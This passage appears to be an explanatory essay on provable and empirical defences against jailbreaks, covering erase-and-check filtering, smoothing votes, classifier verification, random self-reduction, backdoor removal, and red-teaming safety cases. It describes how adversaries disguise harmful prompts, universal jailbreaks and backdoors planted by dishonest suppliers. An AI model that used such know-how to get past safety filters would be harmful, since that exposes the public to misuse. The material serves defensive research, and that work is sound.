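A method called erase-and-check gives a different kind of guarantee, without using random noise. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an adversary disguises a harmful prompt by adding up to 20 words at the end. One of the 21 versions with 0 to 20 words removed from the end is then the original prompt, so erase-and-check blocks the disguised prompt whenever the filter recognises the original. If the added words can be anywhere, there are far more versions to check. A 100-word prompt has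 166,751 versions with up to three words removed. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) names running time as the method's main limitation. It also reports more false alarms as the number of removable words grows, because each extra version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. The guarantee does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses in their plain form.

Some defences assume the first premise instead of proving it. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble a prompt in N different ways, repair the wording of each copy, and let the model's N answers vote on whether to refuse. They prove that the vote fails with probability at most ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability of at least

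1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, the requirement is 69%. More copies bring it closer to 50% but never below. The theorem is correct, but nobody has shown that the attacker's best prompt meets the requirement, and adding copies helps the attacker if the prompt falls below 50%.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of a natural specification of "harmful behavior" for text. They instead checked classifiers' internal representations of prompts. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers, drew boxes around the resulting points, and calculated the lowest toxicity score anywhere in each box. The last step of these classifiers is simple enough that one calculation covers every point in a box. All three classifiers failed because each had boxes containing points it would let through.

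It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Kezins and colleagues cannot turn such a point back into a prompt, and perhaps no prompt leads to it. The boxes also leave out many toxic texts. For the largest classifier, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of those held back for testing, so even a perfect result would not have covered the rest.

### Replacing a chosen input with random ones

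For some functions, a tester can query random inputs instead of the adversary's input. Computer scientists call this random self-reduction. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used it in a 1993 paper to correct faulty programs. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), their method can turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability, without inspecting the original program's code.

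Take the function f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and suppose a program P gives the wrong answer for 10 of the 101 possible inputs, including 5. An adversary who knows this always asks for f(5). Running P on 5 again and again gives the same wrong answer. Instead, the tester draws a random number r from 0 to 100 and calculates

P(x + r) − P(r)

with all sums modulo 101. If r is 60, P has to work out f(65), which is 51, and f(60), which is 16. The difference is 35, the correct value of f(5).

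This works because 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x, whatever r is. For any x, as r runs from 0 to 100, x + r takes every value modulo 101 exactly once. So each input P receives is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, whatever x the adversary chooses. Each call goes wrong with probability 10/101, so the chance that at least one does is at most 20/101, or about 20%.

If P is wrong on at most one input in eight, each round errs with probability at most 1/4 for every x. This is a worst-case bound, like Rabin's. But as with smoothing, the tester has to take a majority vote, so reaching an error of 2^−80 takes nearly 400 rounds instead of the forty that Miller–Rabin needs.

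The tester does need to know that P is right on most inputs, but this is an average, which random tests measure well. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes how a tester first examines the program and, if the program passes, a corrector makes it reliable on every input. For a linear function, the tester can check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for random x and y without knowing the right answers. It needs a further check to confirm that P computes 7x and not, say, 8x.

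### The structure that harmfulness lacks

In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow give a general definition of random self-reducibility with two conditions. First, f(x) can be calculated from the values of f at some random inputs, and the result is correct for at least three quarters of the random draws. Second, the distribution of each random input may depend only on the length of x.

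Polynomials of low degree meet both conditions. To find the value of a polynomial of degree d at a chosen point, the tester draws a random line through that point, asks for the values at d + 1 other points on the line, and uses them to compute the value at the chosen point. The linear example is the case d = 1. Many other functions probably have no such method. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that, unless a widely held belief about the difficulty of computation is false, NP-complete problems have no random self-reduction in which the tester picks all the random inputs at once. These hard problems include many scheduling and routing tasks.

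For harmful prompts, a self-reduction would have to turn a request for help with a weapon into several random prompts. Each random prompt, taken alone, would need the same probability distribution as if the original had been a request for a recipe of the same length. A formula would then have to recover the correct verdict on the original from the verdicts on the random prompts. Nobody knows of an operation on prompts that makes this possible, as addition does for 7x. Two harmless questions can combine into a harmful request, so the verdicts on the parts don't determine the verdict on the whole.

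Rewording the prompt at random does not give a guarantee for every input, because the new versions still depend on the original. If the adversary has found a kind of request that the model handles badly, the rewordings are likely to be of the same kind.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to defend against planted backdoors. Smoothing fails against a dishonest supplier, who can corrupt a model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Self-reduction spreads the questions over the entire distribution, where most of the answers must be right, so it can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect.

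Their proofs assume nothing about the model, but they require the correct labels to nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or another suitable function, such as a shallow decision tree. They also show that no method of this sort can work for every distribution of data. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

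Neither smoothing nor self-reduction gives a guarantee against an attacker who can write any prompt. Red-teamers can at least search among all prompts, and a developer can record who searched, for how long, with what access, and what they found. Gray Swan's tests of Claude are an example.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a hypothetical developer could use such records to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Three of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the method builds on the institute's published principles for evaluating safeguards.

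The developer first asks experts to compile requests that represent a path to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil them, which gives a curve for each red-teamer of the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Where a real user would have lost an account, the developer adds the time it would take to get another. The developer then combines these curves with estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying, and calculates the expected harm the model would add. If that harm exceeds a set threshold, the developer doesn't release the model.

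If ten red-teamers search for 100 hours each and find nothing, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 successes per 1,000 hours, assuming successes arrive at a steady rate. An attacker of the same skill would need at least 333 hours on average to find one, which might well put off a lone amateur. But a thousand such attackers who each spent ten hours could still expect up to 30 successes in total. The limit applies to how often people like the red-teamers find failures, not to how many failures exist or how reliably a prompt works once found.

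Once Albrecht and colleagues had found a composite that always passed GNU GMP's fifteen rounds, anyone with the number could use it. A language model's equivalent is a universal jailbreak, a simple method for turning any forbidden request into one the model answers. To prepare for such jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep red-teaming after release, pay for reported jailbreaks, buy them on black markets if they become cheap enough for amateurs, and update the safeguards every 24 hours.

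There is a good case for relying on measurements of the effort an attack takes, because attackers have limited time and money. A safeguard works if getting past it takes more time or money than the harm is worth to them. Much of cryptography rests on similar evidence, since nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. Trust in the Baillie–PSW primality test also rests on such evidence, since decades of searching have found no composite number that passes it.

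But those searches had advantages that red-teaming lacks. Mathematicians worldwide have worked on the same fixed test, and any of them could check a claimed exception in moments. A red team has weeks or months with a new model, and its members may share blind spots with the developers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, and giving it extra advantages because real attackers may try much harder. The size of those advantages is a matter of judgement. An estimate of effort can also become outdated as soon as somebody builds a better tool, as Gray Swan did when it trained its stronger attacker.

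Clymer and colleagues say their argument assumes that the test requests represent what attackers would ask for, that the red-teamers are more capable than the attackers, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. The argument covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer would need a separate argument for a well-funded group of experts.
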